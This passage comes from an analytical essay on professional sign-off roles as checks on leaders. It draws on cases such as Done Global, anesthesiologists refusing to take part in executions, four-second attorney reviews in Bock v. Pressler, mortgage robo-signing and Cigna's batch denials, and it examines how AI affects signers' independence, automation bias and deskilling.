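Pharmacies were harder to replace. National chains began to block Done's prescriptions in 2022, and a chain can stop thousands of prescriptions with one decision. Done's leaders first falsely told the chains that the company had robust compliance measures. The Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* alleges that Done then set up a second entity, Mindful Mental Wellness, to circumvent the refusals. According to the IRS, evidence at the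 trial supported this allegation. Done's leaders had replaced one set of signers, but they got past the pharmacies by disguising where the requests came from.

The scheme distributed more than 37 million pills. In July 2026, a judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, about four years after journalists first reported that Done made Adderall too easy to get. The sentences may deter other executives, but they came much too late to protect the patients.

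### Anesthesiologists and the death penalty

Refusals by medical professionals have stopped executions in two American states. These cases are the best evidence that signers can refuse collectively, leaving no one willing to replace them. The professionals were needed to monitor or sedate a prisoner, not to sign a document, but a court had reserved that task for people with their qualifications.

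California planned to execute Michael Morales just after midnight on February 21, 2006, using a sedative, a paralysing drug and a third drug that stops the heart and causes extreme pain in anyone still conscious. Fogel (2008), the judge in the case, writes in *In the Eye of the Storm* that he gave the state a choice between using sedatives alone and having someone trained in anesthesia ensure Morales was unconscious. The state chose the second option, but called off the execution after two anesthesiologists withdrew.

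Denno (2007), in *The Lethal Injection Quandary*, reports that officials needed just one day to recruit the two anesthesiologists, whom they promised anonymity. The American Medical Association and other medical societies then protested loudly. The day before the execution, an appeals court issued an opinion stressing that the two would have to act if something went wrong, not just watch. That evening Fogel learned that they were unwilling to go ahead. In a statement quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*, they called what the court was now asking of them "ethically unacceptable".

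The state asked to use the sedative alone, and Fogel agreed on the condition that a licensed person inject it directly. A prison spokesman told the Associated Press that no licensed professional had come forward (*California delays execution*), but Fogel notes that the two sides disputed whether the state had been unable to find anyone or had chosen not to.

The Morales case is weaker evidence of collective refusal than it first appears. Two anesthesiologists had agreed within a day, and their refusal succeeded partly because it came so late. If the warrant had lasted another month, the state might have found two others. Later litigation did more to prevent other executions. In December 2006 Fogel found the state's procedure deficient, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* records that a state office rejected a proposed single-drug replacement in 2016.

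Missouri offers better evidence because officials there had time to look. In June 2006 a federal judge ordered the state to have a board-certified anesthesiologist take part in executions. The Los Angeles Times article *Missouri Says It Can’t Find Execution Doctor* reports that officials wrote to 298 anesthesiologists in Missouri and southern Illinois, and none accepted. If each had independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 298 would refuse would have been less than one in a trillion. If each had had a 99 percent chance, it would have been about 5 percent. Either almost no anesthesiologist would have agreed on their own, or something had led them to refuse together.

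Two days after the order, Wittenauer reported in *Anesthesiologists unwilling to assist in Missouri executions* that some anesthesiologists were reluctant to take part because they feared crossing an ethical line and losing their practice as a result. Two days later, the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists urged its 40,000 members to "steer clear" of executions. In 2010 the board that certifies American anesthesiologists decided to revoke the certification of members who took part. Doctors in some other states have nevertheless helped with executions, so the norm has never bound the whole medical profession.

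Missouri never found an anesthesiologist to replace the signer, but it got the requirement for one removed. JURIST's *Missouri lethal injection procedures ruled constitutional* (2007) reports that an appeals court reversed the judge's order about a year later.

The anesthesiologists had advantages that Done's clinicians lacked. Everyone knew what an execution was, the request was public, and the profession's leaders had taken a position on that exact act. One stimulant prescription looks much like another, and a clinician who sees one patient's file may not know that the company is handing out millions of pills. False accounts can also look ordinary to an auditor who hasn't seen evidence of fraud. The seventh premise is therefore more plausible when a harmful act is easy to recognize than when leaders can break it up into many ordinary-looking requests.

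### What the next signer finds out

A refusal is harder to bypass if the next person asked to sign learns about it. The rules on disclosing refusals are much stronger for auditors than for prescribers.

When a public company changes auditors, it must announce the change within four business days and state whether it dismissed the old firm or the firm left. It must also describe any recent disagreement over accounting that would have affected the audit report. The old auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. If the company had already consulted the new firm about how to treat a transaction or what opinion to expect, it may have to disclose that too.

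Before accepting the job, the new auditor must also ask the old one about disagreements and management's honesty. The company has to give permission, but withholding it would itself be a warning. One refusal therefore makes the next firm more likely to refuse, whereas the simple formula keeps that chance constant.

Under these rules, a company needn't explain a dismissal if there was no reportable disagreement, so an executive who expects a dispute can dismiss the auditor before it becomes formal. Lennox found that many American companies shopped for favorable audit opinions in the 1990s, even though they already had to disclose auditor changes.

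The difficulty of replacing an engineer depends mainly on how much work the successor must do. Florida has one of the stricter rules. An engineer who wants to reuse plans that another engineer has sealed must notify the original engineer by certified letter and be able to show that he or she has recreated all the original work, including calculations and site visits. The drawings themselves can stay the same. At Larkmoor, getting a new seal could then take several weeks instead of a weekend. The successor would also have a good chance of finding the fault that made the first engineer refuse. But the rule applies only to plans that already carry a seal. If the first engineer refused to seal them, the successor would have only the general duty of responsible charge and might never hear about the refusal.

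Attorneys often need a court's permission to withdraw from a pending case, so the judge at least learns of the change, but their duty of confidentiality generally stops them from explaining why they want to leave. A prescriber's refusal leaves even less of a trace outside the patient's own record. State databases show clinicians which controlled drugs a pharmacy has dispensed to a patient, but not which prescriptions other clinicians declined to write.

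### How AI changes the number of people a leader can ask

AI lets the same number of licensed people serve more clients. Suppose a state has 1,000 structural engineers, ten of whom would seal anything for a fee, and each of the ten can produce convincing paperwork for 30 projects a year. Together they can supply 300 dishonest seals a year. If AI writes the calculations and each can handle 1,000 projects, they can supply 10,000. The other 990 engineers are as honest as before, but a developer they turn away can now find a dishonest engineer with time for the project.

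AI would also make the paperwork more convincing. BF Borgers' staff had to copy old papers and change the dates, which leaves traces an inspector can find. A language model could write a new, plausible file for every client.

AI might shrink the profession. If one engineer can do the work of ten, fees will fall and many engineers will leave, so leaders will have fewer people to ask for a signature. This strengthens the check only if the honest engineers stay. Careful checking takes time even with AI, so signers who skip it can charge less and may be more likely to stay in business. Ten dishonest engineers might make up 1 percent of the profession today and 10 percent after it shrinks. Rules that require personal effort, such as California's citation check for attorneys, counter this if somebody enforces them.

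AI will also make it easier to search for a signer. Missouri's officials had to write to 298 anesthesiologists, and the letters soon became public. AI could send a tailored request to every engineer in a state in an afternoon, though this would alert hundreds of potential witnesses. A cautious leader would rather predict who will say yes and ask only that person. Lennox's research shows that this can be predicted to a useful degree, since it relies on estimating which opinions companies would get from different auditors. A company could use AI and public records to make the same estimates before choosing its auditor, so nobody would see a refusal.

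Some very small companies already buy licensed signatures from outside. Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, had a staff of two in early 2026, the founder and his brother, and relied on AI for much of its software, advertising and customer service. Other companies supplied the prescribers and the pharmacies. This is lawful if the prescribers exercise real judgment. A supplier with many clients can lose one and stay in business, so it has more freedom to refuse than a prescriber on the payroll of a company like Done.

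But a network of contracted signers can also make substitution automatic. Suppose Larkmoor sends prescription requests to a network of fifty clinicians. If one declines, the software offers the request to the next without showing the earlier refusal. If a request isn't plainly wrong and each clinician would refuse it with probability 0.9, there is a 99.5 percent chance that someone in the network will sign. No executive has to fire anyone or even know that 30 clinicians said no. The network's owner could prevent this by attaching every refusal to the file, or by refusing on behalf of all fifty once several had objected. The owner would then be a stronger check than any one clinician, but Larkmoor would have only one person to win over.

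### Investors in audit firms

Private-equity funds, which buy companies to sell them at a profit within several years, have been buying into American accounting firms since about 2021. Grant Thornton and Baker Tilly, two of the largest firms after the biggest four, both took such investment in 2024.

State laws generally require certified public accountants to own a majority of any firm that issues audit opinions, so an investment fund can't buy one outright. The usual solution is to split the firm in two. Accountants own the licensed firm, which signs the audits. The fund invests in a second company, which sells tax and consulting services and supplies the licensed firm with staff, offices and technology. On paper, nobody at the fund has any say over an audit opinion.

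The worry is that the fund controls much of what an audit partner depends on. A partner who refuses to sign may lose a client that also pays the second company for other work. A fund that has borrowed heavily and hopes to sell in three years will mind that loss. It can press the partner through budgets, staffing and bonuses without mentioning the audit.

Partners shared in the firm's profits, so they had a financial reason to please clients long before these funds invested. Outside investors can also pay for better technology, and a large firm with many clients can more easily afford to lose one. A scandal could destroy the value of the investment, so a sensible fund should want its partners to refuse to sign off on an obvious fraud. Pressure to sign is more likely in doubtful cases, where signing hurts the firm only if the company later collapses.

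Ownership also affects how many independent auditors a company can approach. Independence rules generally bar an audit firm from auditing companies that its investors control, so other businesses in the same fund's portfolio have fewer auditors to choose from. If one fund bought several competing audit firms, they could all come under the same pressure at once, and a client that one of them refused might find the others unusually willing to sign. A regulator counting firms would still see them as separate signers.

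Done had a similar division between the licensed practice and the business behind it. The Department of Justice describes a medical company that Brody "purportedly owned", affiliated with the technology company that Ruthia He ran. Done told outsiders that independent clinicians were in charge, but according to the DEA, Ruthia He had the final say over clinical practices despite having no medical training. An audit firm's accountants are backed by much stronger professional rules than Done's clinicians were. Still, owning the firm on paper is poor evidence that a licence-holder can refuse to sign if somebody else decides who gets work and what they earn.

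## When a signature becomes a rubber stamp

An organization has no reason to replace a signer who approves everything. Such a signer meets the legal requirement but stops nothing, and because they never refuse or resign, nobody is warned that the check has failed.

When most of the work is sound, a careful signer can look much like a rubber-stamper from outside, because both approve nearly all of it. They differ only in how they treat defective work. Rubber-stamping means approving defective work at nearly the same rate as sound work, so a signature carries information only if the signer approves defective work less often.

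Suppose 500 out of 10,000 files, or 5 percent, are defective. One signer approves 99 percent of the sound files and 95 percent of the defective ones, and so signs 9,405 sound files and 475 defective ones. Of the signed files, 4.8 percent are defective, barely below the original 5 percent. A second signer approves as many sound files but only half of the defective ones. That leaves 250 defective files among 9,655 signed ones, or 2.6 percent.

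The odds that a signed file is defective equal the odds before anyone checked it multiplied by the ratio of the signer's pass rate for defective files to their pass rate for sound ones. This ratio is 0.96 for the first signer, 0.51 for the second, and 1 for a perfect rubber stamp.

The ratio can vary with the kind of defect. An attorney might catch every wrong address in a stack of complaints but miss that the client has no right to sue.

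### Four seconds for a lawsuit

In 2011, an attorney at a New Jersey debt-collection firm was signing in roughly this way, with the help of form documents and database searches. McNulty (2014), the trial judge, describes the process in his opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*.

Daniel Bock owed money on a credit card. Midland Funding, which said it had bought the debt, electronically sent a law firm his name, address, balance and a few other details. Staff who were not attorneys checked that nothing was missing. An outside vendor's software then screened out debtors who had died, had gone bankrupt or had no verifiable address, and the firm's own software ran similar checks. The firm mailed Bock a form letter. When he had not paid after 35 days, more non-attorney staff reviewed the data, confirmed that the deadline for suing had not passed, and generated a one-page complaint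 from a template.

The complaint then joined an electronic queue for Ralph Gulko, the attorney who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. He saw the draft on one monitor and a summary of the data on another, along with any warnings from the earlier checks. If the two matched and he saw no warning, he typed "GD", for "good". This added his electronic signature and sent the complaint on for filing.

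Computer records showed that Gulko had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected 10. Even if he had spent a full eight hours on them, he would have had only 43 seconds for each. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400, and on some days as many as 1,000.

Nobody at the firm had read Bock's credit card agreement or the document that supposedly transferred his debt to Midland, yet the complaint began by alleging that Midland owned the account. Gulko did reject ten complaints, so his signature may have provided some information about clerical errors. But he would have approved a complaint just as readily if Midland had never bought the debt, so his signature provided no information about who owned it.

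The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple, and that its forms and computers were sufficient for them. It called its standardized method the "secret sauce" that let it compete. This defence has some merit, because if nearly all the files are sound, reading each one closely takes a lot of time and catches few errors. But even if the files were sound before they reached Gulko, that doesn't show that his signature added anything.

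McNulty accepted that a law firm may automate its work, but he ruled that the complaint violated the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that bans misleading statements in debt collection. He held that an attorney who signs a complaint implies that he or she drafted it or reviewed it carefully, and that a reasonable inquiry gave grounds to believe it. Both implications were false, so it didn't matter whether Bock owed the money. The judge wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it," though he conceded that people could disagree about how much review is enough.

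Courts had already developed this rule, known as meaningful attorney involvement, in cases about collection letters. In a 1993 case, a company had sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher. The letters carried a copy of an attorney's signature, but no employee had looked at the debtors' files. In a 2002 case, an attorney had looked at almost every account, but perhaps for only a few seconds each, and the court found that this only gave the appearance of compliance. A New York judge went further in 2009 and held that an attorney must at least read the credit card agreement and the client's file before suing.

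### What the debtor was owed

The firm appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that people suing in federal court over a violation of a statute must also have suffered a concrete injury. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (Rendell, 2016), the appeals court therefore sent the case back for a decision on whether Bock had suffered such an injury, without ruling on attorney involvement.

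The firm argued that Bock had suffered no harm. He didn't deny owing the debt, and he had settled the firm's claim of more than $8,000 for $3,000. If the review was poor, the firm said, the only loser was its client, which may not have received the legal work it paid for. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, McNulty (2017) disagreed. A debtor who wrongly believes an attorney has found the claim sound might pay for a lawyer or accept a bad settlement. McNulty restored the judgment of $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss.

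He also noted that the law entitles a debtor to the truth about whether an attorney reviewed the case, not to a review. A collection firm can therefore comply by taking its attorneys' names off its letters. It can't leave an attorney's name off a lawsuit on behalf of a company, because an attorney has to sign the complaint. The signature requirement turned a ban on misleading statements into a duty to review.

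A regulator probably did more to change the industry than Bock's $1,000 did. In April 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the firm had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, and that its attorneys had sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. The firm won the vast majority by default because the debtors never defended themselves. The bureau's order imposed a $1 million penalty on the firm and two of its partners, and barred them from suing unless they had reviewed documents showing that the particular debt was accurate and enforceable. *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*, an article in the trade publication insideARM, reported the following year that collection firms had already changed their practices after this order and a similar one. But the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, pointed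 out that what counts as meaningful involvement was still unsettled.

### Approving the process instead of the file

In an Ohio case, another judge took a broader view of meaningful involvement. The law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent 4.2 million collection letters in about six years, and its own compliance officer testified that its attorneys formed no judgment about the validity of a debt before a letter went out. Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, nevertheless agreed with an advisory jury that the bureau had failed to prove its case. He considered the attorneys meaningfully involved because they had written the templates, chosen the criteria by which software removed unsuitable accounts, and vetted the clients.

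The decision concerned letters, and the firm required an attorney to review an account before suing. But the reasoning would appeal to an organization run by AI. An attorney could approve once the system that drafts complaints, then claim involvement in every complaint it produced.

Good design can be worth more than a careful final check. If attorneys improve a process so that 1 percent of its files are defective instead of 5 percent, they do better than the careful signer in the example, who left 2.6 percent defective. But the designers' involvement ends before the individual files appear. Suppose an attorney approved Larkmoor's system in January, and the chief executive told it in June to sue five union organizers. A final signer who read the five complaints would have an occasion to refuse, but the attorney who approved the system would not.

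### Robo-signing

Mortgage companies signed documents at a similar pace before 2010. In about half of US states, a lender had to go to court to take a borrower's home, and judges often decided these cases without a trial, relying heavily on an affidavit in which someone at the lender swore to personal knowledge of the debt. The signers were employees without professional licences, so they held sign-off roles only in a loose sense, but the law did require a human to swear to the facts.

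After reports that employees were signing affidavits without reading them, the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) examined five large mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures. The inspector general defined "robosigning" as signing automatically, without properly reviewing or verifying the facts. Anderson (2012), in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*, concluded that all five had used flawed processes. In two years, they had submitted 34,357 insurance claims on homes they had foreclosed on through the courts, and a government insurance program had paid them more than $4.1 billion.

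A team leader at the servicer Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. Buck (2012) reports in *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* that he routinely signed them without looking at the supporting documents. At Wells Fargo, signers handled hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. The HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) sampled 21 Wells Fargo loans and found that in every case the signer had not verified the facts in the affidavit.

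Some of the Wells Fargo signers had the title "vice president of loan documentation", and their only duty as vice presidents was to sign. Some had little education beyond high school and little banking experience. Notaries, who by law had to watch the signing, often stamped the papers later or lent their stamps to others. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about this and that management had told them to carry on, though one of the managers said she didn't recall it.

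Some of the affidavits were accurate. Ally said in October 2010 that it had so far found no evidence of an inappropriate foreclosure. But at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, Anderson found amounts of debt that were unsupported or added up wrongly. Judges had no way to tell the accurate affidavits from the inaccurate ones, because the signers would have sworn to either.

In February 2012 the five servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general. It covered other foreclosure violations as well, and more than $20 billion of it went to relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. The servicers also had to ensure that anyone who signed an affidavit had reviewed reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose.

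### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were signing off on claim denials in batches. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures on the bill and picked out claims that didn't match the company's criteria. According to the report, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

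If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. At five minutes each, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it denied nobody care because it ran after patients had been treated. Denying a claim at that stage doesn't take away treatment already given, but it can leave the patient with the bill.

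Several patients sued, and in *Suzanne Kisting-Leung, et al. v. Cigna Corporation, et al* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. The ruling was based on the terms of the insurance plans, which the patients said promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. It did not set a minimum time for a doctor's review. It also did not establish that the 1.2-second figure was correct, because a judge at that stage generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

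The order also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to prove that a signature was a rubber stamp. Three of the six plaintiffs lost the claims that depended on PxDx because a Cigna medical officer said the system had not reviewed their cases, and they had no evidence otherwise. Another plaintiff had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but he said he learned about the practice only from ProPublica. Bock was luckier because the law firm's computers had recorded how long his file was open.

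### Telling a rubber stamp from a careful signer

Time per file is the easiest measure to collect, and a very short time is good evidence against a signer, because nobody can read a contract in four seconds. But a signer may have studied the matter earlier, and McNulty said he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had already known the relevant documents. A long time proves little, because a signer can leave a file open while answering email. If managers reward longer reviews, software can keep each file on the screen for three minutes.

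The share of files a signer rejects is also easy to measure, but readers can learn very little from it alone. The table compares the two signers from the earlier example with two others.

| Signer | Defective files received | Sound files passed | Defective files passed | All files rejected | Defective files among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 5% | 99% | 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
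| Careful | 5% | 99% | 50% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Careful, with cleaner files | 0.4% | 99% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Rejects at random | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The signer who rubber-stamps files and the careful signer who receives cleaner ones both reject 1.2 percent. The signer with the highest rejection rate chooses which files to reject at random, so their review contributes nothing.

Gulko rejected 10 of 673 complaints, or 1.5 percent. He could have caught every defective complaint if only 1.5 percent were defective, but at most about 7 percent of them if 20 percent were. The rejection rate doesn't establish which is true, so the case against him rests on the four seconds and the documents he never saw. The rate also leaves out any requests that were never made because someone expected him to refuse.

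Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether a signature has become a rubber stamp. A supervisor puts files with known defects into the queue, counts how many the signer catches, and removes any that get through. Airports test security screeners similarly, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The test doesn't need to be large. Suppose a careless signer catches 5 percent of defective files and a careful one catches half. If a supervisor plants 20 defective files and requires the signer to catch at least five, the chance that the careless signer passes is less than 1 percent, and so is the chance that the careful one fails. The supervisor should also check how many sound files each signer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would pass.

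Planted errors test only for defects that somebody thought to plant. If Gulko's supervisors had planted wrong addresses, he might have scored well even though he never checked who owned the debt. Signers may also learn to recognize planted files, for example because they look artificial.

A more serious problem is that whoever runs the test learns which signers are lax. A regulator could retrain those signers, but a leader with something to hide could send them the work. A good score also shows only that the signer notices defects, and an auditor who catches every planted error may still sign false accounts when the chief executive asks.

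### Whether someone to blame is enough

A signature given without thought still identifies a person. Some defenders of sign-off rules would say this is worth having even if the signer reads nothing, because victims know whom to sue and signers know they may have to answer for the result.

Robo-signing gives this view some support. Because the Ally team leader's name was on the affidavits, lawyers in two foreclosure cases could question him under oath, and he admitted he had not checked the facts. His second deposition took place in June 2010, and by late September Ally had suspended evictions in 23 states. If a computer had produced unsigned statements of debt, nobody would have had to admit to swearing falsely. A signature given without checking can therefore help investigators, although in this case many borrowers had already lost their homes.

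Blame might also make signers more careful, but the incentive is often weak. Suppose a collection firm spends $50 to have an attorney review a file for 15 minutes, and the only risk of skipping the review is having to pay $1,000 to a debtor who sues and wins. The review then pays for itself only if at least one debtor in 20 would do so. A firm that loses must also pay the debtor's legal fees. If those are $30,000, the threshold falls to about one in 620. Even that may be too many to expect, since most of these debtors never answered the original lawsuit. Regulators can also fine firms, but the CFPB's $1 million penalty came to at most $5 for each lawsuit the firm had filed.

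The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a stronger objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the backup driver, who had allegedly been watching a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

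Her objection applies well to a signer who has no time to read. Larkmoor could pay an attorney generously to sign 700 AI-written complaints a day. If one turned out fraudulent, the company could point to the signature and say a professional had approved it. The company would be paying partly for the attorney to bear liability, which might make its leaders more willing to take risks. Wells Fargo's vice presidents of loan documentation were in a similar position, with an impressive title but no power over the process.

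The signer doesn't have to be the only one held responsible, though. Bock sued the firm, and the federal regulator penalized two of its partners. If the people who set the pace of work are reliably held responsible too, they have a reason to give signers enough time. Elish's objection is most serious where the law treats a signature as a complete defence for everyone above the signer.

Even then, the threat of punishment can't make a signer stop a harmful file after looking at it for four seconds, because the signer doesn't know there is anything to refuse. It can only make people unwilling to sign under such conditions. An attorney who fears being blamed might turn down the job when Larkmoor describes the workload, or insist on reading each complaint. The company would have to slow down or hire more attorneys if enough of them did this, but if only a few did, it would hire the others.

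## How AI changes what the signer can judge

The fifth premise, that the signer will be able to recognize the harm, is more plausible for a signer who has an hour for a file and wants to use it well than for one who has four seconds. But AI can mislead the careful signer too. People find it hard to set aside a confident wrong answer once they have read it, and their skills can fade if they stop using them. A signer whose organization runs on AI also has fewer colleagues who might tell them bad news. However, AI can examine far more records than a person could, and if it makes few mistakes, the signer has fewer to find.

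### Reviewing a confident wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An auditor makes the first kind of error by believing an AI's false report that a customer has paid, and the second by overlooking a suspicious contract because the AI didn't flag it.

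In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and all had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20.

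That average probably understates the harm, since only three of the six cases contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points on each case with errors. Using the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably even larger.

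The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline, though correct advice helped them a great deal.

This concern predates chatbots. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly, but only 46 percent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It also cites a study in which bad advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Part of the problem is therefore bad advice from any source. A partner is also likely to be misled by a junior's mistaken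 memo, and replacing the junior with AI may not increase that risk for any one memo.

Some professionals may trust AI too little. In an experiment that the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, auditors assessed a client's discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. A valuation specialist always warned that management's proposed rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Beforehand, the auditors wrote about their strongest or weakest skills, partly to test whether feeling competent made them readier to accept AI-based information (Gies Business, 2026). An auditor who disregards a warning because AI helped produce it lets management's figure stand. In an earlier experiment by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when their firm's AI contradicted it than when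 a human specialist did.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports some reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics. Researchers checked whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, and their software could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have reacted to a serious error.

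It's hard to say how far the experiments apply to people who sign for a living. A signer has a licence to lose and should take more care than a volunteer with a fictional patient. But three errors in six cases is far more than a good system would make, and people generally miss more of the things they rarely see. Most of the experiments tested physicians, and engineers or attorneys might behave differently.

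How hard an answer is to check may be a better guide to the risk of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which an AI's explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. An attorney can look up a citation in five minutes, but an audit partner who doubts an AI's estimate of a client's bad debts may have to redo most of it, so automation bias should be a bigger problem for the partner.

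### Whether the signer keeps the skill

A signer who distrusts the AI's answer still needs enough skill to find the right one. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The AI was on some days and off others, so the same physicians still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

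Before AI was introduced, the physicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

But the study was observational, and the physicians may also have been more hurried in the second period. The centres did 1,382 examinations in that period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study had no data on how long the physicians spent inspecting the bowel.

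The drop was also uneven. Detection by the five female physicians fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the decline among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, suggested that physicians with a reliable tool may shift attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They thought this shift would be unsafe only if institutions failed to preserve the skills physicians need when the AI is absent or wrong. Three members of the study team replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating". Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*,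 notes that the paper has since received a formal correction.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, did not find the same decline. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian physicians across 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away, and counted how often the physicians found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

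| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced physicians' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The trial is reassuring, but it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced physicians includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

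An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes another colonoscopy study as a sign that physicians learn from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The claim that AI makes experts worse at their jobs is therefore plausible but far from established.

Law students may learn from AI if they use it at the right stage. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial of roughly 100 students, run by professors at the University of Minnesota. Students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, even after losing access to it. But Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor. The trial is better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

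Bauer gives a theoretical reason to worry more as AI improves. Suppose a signer works through a share h of the cases and merely approves the rest. Let π be the rate at which the AI fails, φ the speed at which people learn from its failures, and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. In Bauer's model, the signer's skill stays constant if

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

If φ and γ are equal, the signer has to work through 77 percent of the cases when the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and 99 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. Signers therefore need more practice as the AI improves, because they have fewer failures to learn from.

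The result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer gets some practice even when the AI agrees. If people learn from correct answers too, much less practice may be enough. Bauer's formula is therefore most relevant to a signer who sees only finished work.

Future signers may have a more serious problem. The Polish physicians learned their trade long before they used AI. Today's audit partners spent years as juniors matching invoices to contracts, and presumably learned to recognize false invoices partly from that work. If AI does all of that work, the partners of 2045 may never acquire the skill. No study of experienced professionals over a few months can measure that loss.

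### The people beneath a chief executive's signature

A chief executive can't personally know whether a large company's accounts are right, so many companies rely on written assurances from managers, known as sub-certification. The practice became widespread after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though the act doesn't require it.

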